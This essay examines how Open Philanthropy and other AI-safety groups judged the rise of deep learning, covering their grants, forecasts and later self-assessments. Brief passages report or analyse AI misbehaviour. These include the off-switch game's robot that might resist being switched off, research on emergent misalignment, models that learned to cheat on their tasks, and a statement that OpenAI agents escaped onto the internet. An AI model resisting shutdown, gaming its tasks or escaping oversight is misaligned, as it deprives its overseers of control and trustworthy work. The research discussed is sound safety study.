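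## Was Open Philanthropy late to deep learning, and what does it say now?

Open Philanthropy was slow to accept that advanced AI was dangerous, but it already took neural networks seriously when it made its first grant in the field in August 2015. It was slower to fund work on making them safe. Its leaders have since admitted that AI developed faster than they expected and that their technical grants started slowly, but they mostly describe their AI work as an early bet that succeeded.

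As a funder, Open Philanthropy faced different choices from a research group like MIRI. It could afford to support several approaches rather than pick one, but it could only fund people who wanted to do the work, and it needed staff who could tell good proposals from bad ones.

### Karnofsky's doubts about AI risk

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that in 2007 he first met people who worried about AI. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that it might not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the arguments of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He guessed that the experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them. He also thought the institute's staff had an unrealistic picture of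 their own abilities, partly because they thought they might build AGI themselves.

His writing at the time supports his memory. In 2010, he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He was therefore already distinguishing between the problem and the organisation before he changed his mind.

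In 2012, a few months before AlexNet, Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. One of his main arguments was about the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, and have the program show people its options and reasoning instead of acting. He expected advanced AI to work like this by default, as most software did, and thought the institute was increasing the danger by concentrating on agents.

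Karnofsky's argument was plausible for ordinary software but much weaker for systems like AlphaGo. When engineers train a neural network by reinforcement learning, they don't write a separate step in which the system lists its options and explains them.

### How he changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He learned from them that their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's concerns, or feared looking unserious, but did not necessarily have good reasons for dismissing those concerns. In June 2014 he wrote that people were probably neglecting the problem "despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

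Karnofsky's views changed most after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. He had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because he thought it made much the same case as MIRI. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed there was a problem, and none of the AI researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Reports from the conference convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

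Karnofsky's turn to deep learning was also part of what changed his mind about AI risk. As he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might find it extremely hard to see how a trained system reached its decisions. He had known both were possible but had felt they were unlikely.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. He had concluded that no academic field specialised in the risks of advanced AI, so he could infer very little from the experts' silence.

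In the longer account, he also asked how far he had been mistaken, in the sense that he could easily have changed his mind sooner or had held his views for bad reasons, such as not wanting to associate with low-status people. He did not feel that he had been mistaken in this sense, but he knew of no good way to check. He conceded that other people had educated themselves better with about the same effort, and hoped to recognise the next promising cause faster.

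Karnofsky wrote this frank account four years before GPT-3, so he could not have adjusted it to fit the later success of large language models. He had taken about eight years to change his mind, but for the first four he had no programme that could have made such grants, because GiveWell did not announce the project that became Open Philanthropy until September 2011. His delay could therefore have cost the field at most about four years of funding.

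### The first grants

Open Philanthropy's main early grants show how quickly its commitment grew.

| Year | Recipient | Sum | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | To fund good proposals that would otherwise have missed out, and help start an academic field |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, its unusual approach, and uncertainty about the value of its research |
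| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive expert review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | To gain a seat on OpenAI's board and build a relationship with the company |

It also funded Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

Open Philanthropy's first AI grant added to a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, about $6 million of which was available for the first round of research projects. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 received money. In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), staff wrote that it was too early to know which research would matter, so they were glad to see a wide range. But less than three years after AlexNet, they also noted that deep learning, which included some of the most important current research, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Some strong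 applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the organisers had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI was small because its advisers were unimpressed by the agent foundations papers. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

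A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support to $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget. It remained, on balance, sceptical of MIRI's research. But a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction, and this made Open Philanthropy more confident that MIRI's work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

The OpenAI grant was eight times as large, at $30 million according to the interviewer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky*. A later forum comment, citing Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant, said it was meant to gain influence over OpenAI, which did not especially need the money. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a member of staff guessed that between 35% and 90% of the grant had in effect supported governance, meaning the rules and institutions that affect how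 people develop and use AI. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy thought a company building neural networks was worth influencing, but the $30 million is not a measure of how much it spent on safety research for them.

### Late to AI risk but not to neural networks?

On this evidence, Open Philanthropy was late to recognise the danger of AI but not late to see that neural networks might lead to it. Its choice of advisers supports this. Besides Amodei and Christiano, it asked Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah to review MIRI's papers, and all four either came from machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment. They and Open Philanthropy's staff thought that safety research would probably do best when "closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research". They also considered how useful MIRI's work would be if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years, which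 suggests they did not think this far-fetched.

Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship page is more explicit. To decide which research mattered, Open Philanthropy imagined that people would build powerful AI with "the same general methodologies that are most often used today". It collected research topics from advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and warned applicants that its reading list probably contained too many deep learning papers and too many by people its staff had talked to. But the page mentions Anthropic, which started in 2021, so at least some of the text was written after GPT-3. The page is therefore better evidence of Open Philanthropy's views in 2021 than in 2017.

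A staff member wrote the governance article around the end of 2020, about six months after GPT-3, and called it an "open empirical question" which kinds of AI would transform society. This is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was late to deep learning, because the article was defining transformative AI, not predicting how people would build it. A policy funder can also sensibly prepare for several kinds of AI while thinking that one is by far the most likely.

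The best evidence from that period is a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, of when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative AI model. She estimated how much computation the training would take, partly by comparing neural networks with the brain. She assumed that this amount would fall as algorithms improved, while the amount developers could afford would rise. Her median date was about 2050.

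Cotra therefore treated a large trained network as the likely route to transformative AI and computing power as the main obstacle. She still expected it to take thirty years, an estimate that depended heavily on her inputs. In most of her scenarios, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two or three years. One study she used had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had been halving every 16 months. Over fifteen years, halving every three years cuts the requirement 32-fold, while halving every 16 months cuts it about 2,400-fold. Cotra could reasonably doubt that progress on an old image-recognition task would carry over to a much harder problem, but choosing the slower rate greatly increased her estimate of the computation needed in later years.

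Open Philanthropy can thus fairly claim to have recognised the importance of neural networks early, but that does not show whether it acted as though they might succeed soon.

### Did long forecasts misdirect the money?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting forecasts like Cotra's control its funding. He also objected to another staff member Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the risk of catastrophe was about 5%. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AGI sooner, or thought disaster more likely, had real power over large grants before ChatGPT.

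A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed that "30 years" until AI arrives and a "10%" risk of ruin fairly summarised what Open Philanthropy believed in 2020. But the researcher doubted that these beliefs had much effect on technical grants, because people can do more about AI that arrives soon and so tend to plan for that case even if they think it unlikely. The researcher also recalled asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the funder did not want its grantees to change their views to match its own.

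The most informative reply came from someone, evidently Karnofsky, who had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In 2021 he had given transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. In the reply, he thought it more likely than not to arrive by about 2031. He conceded that his earlier forecasts might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

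He defended the decisions more firmly than the forecasts. He argued that a 10% chance was more than enough to justify urgent action, and said he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. In his experience, people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy, and he thought following their advice would often have made things worse.

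The record supports part of this defence. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he would not have given AI such a high priority without at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. His colleagues were also not unusually slow compared with other forecasters. Cotra's 2020 forecast included training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in prediction contests, expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost only $35 million.

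But a forecast can justify working on a problem and still lead a funder to spend too slowly. Suppose a funder expects to have thirty years and plans to spend $300 million on AI safety evenly over that time. If transformative AI arrives after ten years, two thirds of the money will be unspent. A funder can avoid this by spending faster in case AI comes early, which is roughly what Karnofsky described. One way to check whether Open Philanthropy did this is to look at how fast it increased its technical grants.

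Yudkowsky also complained that Open Philanthropy's moderate warnings drew attention away from more urgent ones. He compared the organisation to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who tells the passengers that there is a 10% chance of trouble within the week. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, for fear of attracting others into building AI. This is one person's memory, but if it is accurate, Open Philanthropy's public forecasts may have sounded calmer than some of its advisers were.

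### The 2022 grants for deep learning

Open Philanthropy made its most explicit commitment to neural networks in April 2022. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, mostly university researchers, who shared $14,459,002. Seven worked on making AI truthful and honest, seven on improving the feedback people give to models, and others on measuring and forecasting risks.

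The grants came almost ten years after AlexNet and nearly two years after GPT-3, but seven months before ChatGPT, so Open Philanthropy wasn't following the public excitement over ChatGPT. The announcement doesn't explain the timing, but improvements in the models are a likely reason. Researchers can't learn much about whether a model is honest until it can answer questions in ordinary language, and few models did this well before GPT-3. A sudden change in Open Philanthropy's forecasts is less likely, since Karnofsky's published estimate was still 50% by 2060 five months earlier.

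This is a good defence of waiting to fund research on honesty, but it doesn't cover everything Open Philanthropy could have funded. Researchers had been able to study the inner workings of neural networks using image classifiers since 2012. Amodei and Olah, two of Open Philanthropy's advisers, proposed experiments on existing systems in 2016. A shortage of researchers may have limited this work more than the models did. A funder can help train more researchers, as Open Philanthropy tried to do with its fellowship, but training takes years.

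### Berger's account of an early bet

In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger counted AI among the organisation's biggest successes. He wrote that from 2015, "seven years before the launch of ChatGPT", it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". He had already given a similar account in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, citing AI and housing reform as examples of early funding that had worked surprisingly well.

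Berger's best example is the programme now called MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of people connected with Stanford. Its first class had five fellows, and it now trains several classes of about 100 a year. MATS reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger mentioned in a footnote that his wife had recently joined its staff. Some of the fellows might have entered the field anyway, but the result was still large for a grant of that size.

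"Jumpstarted" is harder to justify, because others had already started the work. By 2015, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had been working on the problem for about a decade or more, and Musk paid for far more of that year's research projects than Open Philanthropy did. When Open Philanthropy supported MIRI in 2016, it did so partly because MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid attention. Open Philanthropy did make the field much larger and more professional.

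Berger also compared Open Philanthropy's timing with the release of ChatGPT, which makes it look early. In 2015 ChatGPT was seven years away, but AlexNet was already three years old and MIRI was more than a decade old.

Berger did make two concessions, the first about forecasts. He wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and each time it had not. He had spent most of his career on global health and had initially doubted that his colleagues' work on AI was as important or tractable as they thought. In this personal admission, he did not explain how far his doubts had affected spending or whether the colleagues who ran the AI programme had made the same error.

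He also conceded that technical AI safety grants had made a "slow start", which he had discussed in his progress report a year earlier. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made more than 200 such grants, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. Their share of its total giving rose from about 7% to about 15%. The slow start therefore lasted until at least 2024, long after anyone at Open Philanthropy could have doubted that neural networks were the likely route.

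Berger attributed the increase to better models, which he said had made safety experiments more tractable. By early 2025, he wrote, the field mainly lacked money and talent, and no longer useful lines of research. But in 2022 Open Philanthropy had already found 24 people to fund for work on deep learning. If experiments were worth funding then, the state of the technology can't fully explain why technical grants were still growing slowly two years later.

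Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, had given a more direct explanation before the 2025 expansion. Answering a critic who thought the organisation had given technical safety surprisingly little support, he agreed that a staff shortage had limited grants over the previous year or two, as Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people with the technical knowledge to make them. He added that when his colleagues looked for projects they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready for funding.

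Favaloro's explanation puts more of the responsibility on Open Philanthropy, since it decided how many people to hire and how hard to look for them. The 200 grants of 2025 also suggest that an open call with faster approval could bring in many more projects than staff had been finding. Some of those projects would not have existed in 2022, when the field was smaller and the models were weaker, but Open Philanthropy could probably have found some of the rest sooner.

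Berger did not mention the grant to OpenAI in either account, even though it was by far the largest of the early grants and gave Open Philanthropy a seat on the board of the company that later released ChatGPT. He also left out Karnofsky's years of doubt. In the magazine article, Berger wrote that some of the organisation's largest regrets came from not investing in neglected areas sooner, but his example was lead poisoning. AI would have been a natural second example, since Karnofsky had published an account of his own slowness nine years earlier.

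Neither account discusses deep learning by name, so a reader can't learn from Berger whether Open Philanthropy thought it had moved into neural networks too late, too early or at the right time. Donors reading a short history of a foundation may not need to know which technical approach it backed.

### Did it turn too readily?

Some critics have worried that Open Philanthropy was too close to the people building neural networks. In 2017, a forum commenter noticed that everyone on its panel of technical advisers for the MIRI grant had a machine learning background or favoured that approach. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted comparable critics of deep learning when it considered OpenAI. Two of the advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

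Another commenter, who was critical of deep learning, still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. This person could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The first commenter replied with a list of people who had been active on MIRI's research forum, several of whom worked elsewhere at the time of the 2016 review. So Open Philanthropy could have found advisers with a different outlook, although people that close to MIRI, three of whom later joined its staff, would have brought their own bias.

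In 2026, Richard Ngo criticised Open Philanthropy more broadly. He was less troubled by Karnofsky's eight years of doubt than by what he thought was a very similar mistake afterwards, when Open Philanthropy favoured work that had prestige in machine learning and gave theory too little money. In *What just happened?*, he dated the field's shift towards experiments to around the time that OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active. He accepts that the people behind this shift were right to expect AGI from roughly existing methods, but he thinks they never found a sound research strategy to go with that forecast.

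From 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, though it doubted the value of MIRI's research. Dewey, Open Philanthropy's own sceptic of that research, thought MIRI was about the right size. "Starved" would therefore be too strong a word for how Open Philanthropy treated MIRI. But it did put far more money into OpenAI, and it could have paid other people to work on theory.

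The charge about prestige has more support. Open Philanthropy kept the 2016 grant small partly because it feared that a larger one would look like a strong endorsement. It raised the grant in 2017 largely because of one review, and stressed how highly the machine learning community regarded the reviewer. A funder that can't judge research itself has to rely on others, and a good reputation is some evidence of their judgment. But Karnofsky had just concluded that no existing field had real expertise in the risks of advanced AI. If he was right, success in machine learning was limited evidence that someone could judge which research would reduce those risks.

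Open Philanthropy partly allowed for this in its 2016 review. It asked outside academics to help assess how much technical progress MIRI had made, which they were qualified to judge, but relied on its own advisers and staff to decide whether that progress would make AI safer. On the second question, it would have helped to have at least one adviser who doubted that anyone could make neural networks safe.

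## What do other safety groups say about their own timing?

MIRI and Open Philanthropy have both admitted to misjudging how fast AI would progress. The Future of Humanity Institute and Anthropic mostly present themselves as having been early. The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group in London, have described how their work developed but have neither defended its timing nor expressed regret about it.

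### Early to AI, whatever the method

As the Future of Humanity Institute was closing in April 2024, Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that most mainstream thinkers had not expected AI to progress very fast, and that the institute was somewhat unusual in thinking AI might transform the world before long. He thought the surprising progress of machine learning in the 2010s had "vindicated to some extent" the decision to study such possibilities, and that the 2020s had perhaps vindicated it further.

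The dates support him. In 2009 Nick Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, which later helped change Karnofsky's mind. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Dewey later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he assessed MIRI's research. So the institute was already turning to AI when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in September 2012.

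But people could foresee advanced AI without foreseeing that it would come from neural networks. Sandberg wrote that the progress of machine learning surprised even people inside the field, and he did not claim that his colleagues had expected it. The most specific early forecast he mentions is Bostrom's 1997 prediction that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. Bostrom was predicting when the hardware would be ready, so he could be right whichever method people used to program it. Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy also started from computing power.

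Much of the institute's work depended little on how AI was built. One of its papers modelled a race between AI projects that could gain speed by neglecting safety, and found that a winner-takes-all contest might push them to do so. This problem applies equally whether the projects train neural networks or write rules by hand.

The method mattered more for technical research. Some of the institute's early proposals were general, such as keeping an advanced AI isolated from the world or making it indifferent to certain facts. By 2017 its researchers were also working on systems that learn. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), Owain Evans's team had finished a paper on using human intervention to keep reinforcement learning systems from causing catastrophes. A program that learns by trial and error may have to make a disastrous mistake before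 it learns to avoid it, unless a person watches and blocks the worst actions.

In the same update, the institute reported joint safety work with DeepMind and invited people with a machine learning background to apply for internships. It expected to spend part of any additional money on expanding its machine learning research. This was in the quarter when Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, three years before GPT-3. The institute was not slow to start research on learning systems, but it employed few people to do it.

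Sandberg also credited Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute questioned whether advanced AI would need to be an agent with its own goals. Drexler expected people to get most of the benefits from a large collection of AI services. Sandberg thought this had anticipated many later developments, and it did fit the first version of ChatGPT, which answered a question and then stopped. It fits less well with 2026, when companies sell agents that work on their own for hours and OpenAI's agents have escaped onto the internet. Drexler may still be right that people could manage without such agents.

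Sandberg did not mention AI timing among the institute's failures. He thought it had neglected university politics, sent messages that other parts of Oxford misunderstood, and kept an informal structure after growing too large for it. He counted writing about topics "before they become cool" among its strengths. He warned that his account would be biased and incomplete.

The omission has a fairly innocent explanation. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and many of its researchers left. Its leaders could not have recruited a team to study GPT-3, whatever they thought of it. The university was also shutting the institute down, so they had more pressing failures to explain than their choice of research methods.

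### Asking the rest of the field to change

Stuart Russell wanted people who used the prevailing approach to AI to switch to his, and did not plan for the Center for Human-Compatible AI to adopt theirs.

In September 2020, four months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Russell (2020) described the centre's first four years in *Progress Report 2020*. He objected to what he called the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume they have stated it completely and correctly. In his alternative, the machine tries to help people get the future they prefer, but starts out unsure what that is and has to learn it from what they do.

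A 2017 paper from the centre, on what it called the off-switch game, shows why the uncertainty matters. In an invented example, a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2. If it waits, the owner will let a good plan proceed and switch the robot off if the plan is bad, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. More generally, if the plan is worth U to the owner, waiting is worth

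E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where the right-hand side is the best the robot can do by deciding for itself. The two sides are equal if the robot is certain of U, so a certain robot has no reason to wait. Russell acknowledged that a robot which wrongly believed it already knew people's preferences could still resist being switched off.

This argument applies however people build the robot. Russell was criticising fixed objectives, and programmers can give a fixed objective to a neural network or a hand-written program. OpenAI's method for refining ChatGPT partly follows his alternative, because it learns an objective from people's rankings, but training then treats that objective as more or less fixed.

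The centre could therefore work on machine learning without accepting its usual assumptions. Russell reported that it aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, because he wanted his model to become normal in those fields rather than stay within a small safety community. Its researchers also found surprising weaknesses in systems that combine deep learning with reinforcement learning, and looked for ways to make deep networks easier to interpret. He listed this work under "other research outputs", after the papers on the new model. A donor who reviewed AI safety groups at the end of 2020 thought the centre engaged with academic researchers better than many of the others.

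Some of the centre's researchers deliberately avoided relying on any one method. In June 2020, the month after GPT-3, Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed the term "prepotence" (roughly, being beyond human control) in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wanted a concept that would still be useful if the dominant approach to AI changed. Andrew Critch had worked on MIRI's machine learning agenda four years earlier, so he already knew about neural networks. MIRI had given a similar reason for its choice of problems in 2014, when experts disagreed much more about which methods would succeed. By 2020 that reason was weaker for technical methods but still good for a general survey of the dangers.

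In his overview, Russell does not say whether the centre was late to deep learning, but he does admit that it was "in only the first phase" of turning the new model into a practical and safe framework. This second question of timing is more important for his programme because, even if he is right that machines should be uncertain about what people want, companies may build very capable systems in the usual way before anyone knows how to give a large network that kind of uncertainty.

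### A gradual move to language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent s-risks, meaning futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. It grew out of a Swiss student group and was known for years as the Foundational Research Institute. Much of its research is about conflict between powerful AI systems, which it has studied mainly through philosophy and game theory.

One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's proposals, from 2018, is to give an AI a "surrogate goal". If someone could extort concessions from an AI by threatening to hurt people, its designers could give it an equally strong goal of preventing something harmless, such as the creation of a particular useless object. An extortionist might then threaten to make the object instead, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. The proposal applies to any AI that can bargain, however people build it. But to use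 it, researchers have to get a real system to adopt the surrogate goal, and the Center reported a project to do this in language models in its 2023 review.

The Center on Long-Term Risk had moved towards such work in stages. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research agenda that drew on machine learning as well as game theory and international relations. Later that year, in *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the center's staff reported more work on agents that learn by playing against each other, and said they were considering a separate machine learning lab. Research on language models first appears in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*. In its *2025 Plans*, most of the research is on these models.

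| Year | Work with trained systems | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Games between agents that learn by reinforcement | To draw attention to obstacles to cooperation and look for solutions |
| 2022 | First methods for testing how language models cooperate | Strong arguments for experimenting on existing AI |
| 2023 | Further tests, including some on GPT-4 and Claude | To get practice before more advanced models arrived |
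| 2025 | Most research effort | To gain expertise and work more closely with AI companies and safety researchers |

The group's turn to deep learning could reasonably be dated to 2020, 2022 or 2025, depending on the definition. It had begun around the time of GPT-3 if work on learning agents in simple games counts, but the group didn't put most of its research effort into today's leading kind of AI until more than two years after ChatGPT.

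In the group's reviews of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2025, the staff did not ask whether they should have made any of these moves sooner. The 2022 review includes a short history of the group that makes the change look like ordinary growth, labelling 2019 to 2022 "maturation" and mentioning a growing interest in experimental alignment work.

That may be a fair description. Like the honesty research that Open Philanthropy funded in 2022, the work had to wait for better language models. Even in 2023, Jesse Clifton, by then the executive director, was unsure how much researchers could learn from the models of the time about the more advanced systems they hoped to influence, but he wanted to gain experience anyway. This argument is more cautious than the usual case for experiments, and it would have justified starting small in 2020 or 2021.

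The group also took an interest in AI forecasting well before it gave most of its research effort to language models. In 2020 it hired Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a series of posts on AI timelines in 2021 and left for OpenAI the next year. He explained that he had mostly been doing AI forecasting, and that this work benefits from being inside a company that builds AI.

The later work produced results that other researchers could use. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported that its researchers contributed to the discovery of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to behave maliciously in many others. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple preventive technique in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to adopt it when nobody asks. Anthropic found that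 this also worked for models that had learned to cheat on their tasks.

The group continues its theoretical work on bargaining, so it has not given up its original approach. It fears that publicity about s-risks could do harm and keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't judge the balance very well.

### Anthropic's account of scaling

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues in late 2020 or early 2021, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, and founded Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explains how the company's founders came to expect rapid progress.

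Anthropic says that in the mid-2010s some of its team noticed that larger AI systems were "consistently smarter", and suspected that the total computing power used in training mattered most. When they plotted this computing power, they found that the amount used in the largest runs was growing tenfold a year. In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders made the idea precise with scaling laws. The same team then led the work on GPT-3, partly because of these results.

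A scaling law is a formula for how a network's errors fall as developers increase its size, its data or the computing power they use to train it. In the simplest version, the error L depends on computing power C as

L ∝ C^(−α).

Each tenfold increase in C then cuts the error by the same percentage. If α is 0.05, the cut is about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A company can use such a formula to estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it, but not to determine which new abilities the model will have. In early 2017, Constantin, an outsider working from public benchmarks, had seen a similar regularity in image recognition.

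The record supports most of Anthropic's account. OpenAI published the tenfold growth in 2018, and the GPT-3 paper reported fairly smooth gains with size in 2020. Training GPT-3 was also an expensive bet, which is better evidence of what the founders believed than their memories are. The claim about the mid-2010s is harder to check. OpenAI had seen limited value in very large training runs between 2014 and 2016. Some of the founders may well have noticed the pattern by then, but they were describing it in 2023, when it was already clear that the pattern had continued.

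They also recalled having doubts. Anthropic wrote that in 2019 it had still seemed possible that AI would hit a "wall", and named five candidates:

- combining different kinds of input, such as text and images
- logical reasoning
- learning quickly
- applying what a system learned in one task to another
- long-term memory

By 2023 Anthropic thought several of these obstacles had been overcome. If people with access to the best data had such doubts in 2019, outsiders could reasonably have had stronger ones in 2017. But Anthropic's founders began studying neural networks while they still had doubts. In 2016 Amodei and Olah proposed safety experiments on existing systems, and some of the team found understandable components inside image-recognition networks before Anthropic existed.

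Anthropic thus had little reason to apologise for being late. A harder question for its founders is whether they moved too fast, since Ngo and others blame safety researchers at OpenAI for speeding up AI. Anthropic acknowledged a trade-off between studying the most capable models and accelerating the deployment of dangerous ones. It said that it trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. It does not ask in the body of the essay whether training GPT-3 had been a mistake on the same grounds. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, that it did not really discuss anyone's incentives.

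### What would have lasted from an earlier start?

Anthropic justified studying the largest models by arguing that some safety methods only work on large models, and that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities. If so, a group that ignored neural networks in 2015 missed less than it might seem, because the systems it most needed to study did not yet exist.

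The founders of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit started in 2022, made a related argument in a series of posts that year. They compared new machine learning methods to tsunamis that wash away earlier work. AlexNet made most older computer vision techniques irrelevant, and Google's language model BERT did much the same for language processing in 2018. They thought that someone worried about AI in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a safety technique that was still useful in 2022. But such a person could have built datasets and recruited researchers, some of whom would have become professors with students of their own.

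By this standard, the most serious effect of a late start is a shortage of people. Russell's centre did well, with about 25 doctoral students in 2020. He had also added a discussion of AI risk to his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities used. Sandberg's colleagues helped too by publishing at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety was a real science. MIRI made recruitment harder by deciding to keep most of its research private.

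The comparison with tsunamis is less convincing for the years after AlexNet, because neural networks remained in use. Some safety methods from that period have also lasted, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which dates from 2017. Anthropic wrote that Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to correct its own answers according to written principles, would not have been possible without this earlier method. An organisation that took up neural networks in 2015 had a fair chance of producing something durable, probably unlike one that wrote safety methods for the AI of 2008.

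The same posts criticised theory. In the 1980s, many vision researchers treated image recognition as a problem in applied mathematics and did a lot of work on geometry. Deep learning later succeeded without most of it. The founders concluded that researchers can't choose which approach will work and have to accept the one that does. This is good advice for building image recognition systems, but it doesn't answer MIRI's doubt that people could control neural networks, however well they performed. The founders also gave this advice ten years after AlexNet, and they had no organisation to run when the choice was difficult.

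Like Anthropic, they had accepted deep learning, but they disagreed with Anthropic about whether safety researchers should help to advance it. They thought the field was too unpredictable for researchers to spend years making AI more capable in the hope of a particular safety benefit later. Anthropic agreed that the behaviour of AI systems was very hard to predict, even in the near future, but thought this was a reason to keep the most capable models within reach of safety researchers.

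DeepMind has since built its safety plans around deep learning. Its 2025 approach to technical safety focuses on abilities that large models acquire through gradient descent and leaves more speculative risks for later. DeepMind recognises that researchers must start preparing for severe harms before the evidence is clear, but it prioritises risks when it can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise. Nobody could have applied that rule with much confidence in 2014. A group at that time could wait until the method was clear and start late, guess the method, or, like MIRI, look for problems that every method would share.

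## Where does self-interest show in these accounts?

Self-interest shows mostly in what the organisations chose to include and how they explained their failures. They seldom contradicted what they had written at the time. Of the main accounts, MIRI's 2020 update is the hardest to explain by self-interest and Alexander Berger's 2026 letter is the easiest, although Berger also admitted things he could have left out.

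Almost everyone who writes about their own past wants to look good, so readers can't tell a distorted account from an accurate one by motive alone. Researchers who study how people and companies explain their results have run into the same problem.

### How people explain their own results

Self-serving attribution is the tendency to credit success to oneself and blame failure on circumstances. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies and found the bias in nearly all samples. On average, people's explanations of good and bad events differed by 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. The difference was 1.05 in American samples but only 0.30 in Asian ones.

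Companies also tend to explain their results in ways that favour themselves. *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) examined 181 letters to shareholders from American companies in four industries, some covering 1972, a good year for the economy, and others 1974, a bad one. The companies tended to blame poor results on temporary outside causes beyond their control, and to credit good results to their own lasting strengths. The pattern was stronger in the bad year.

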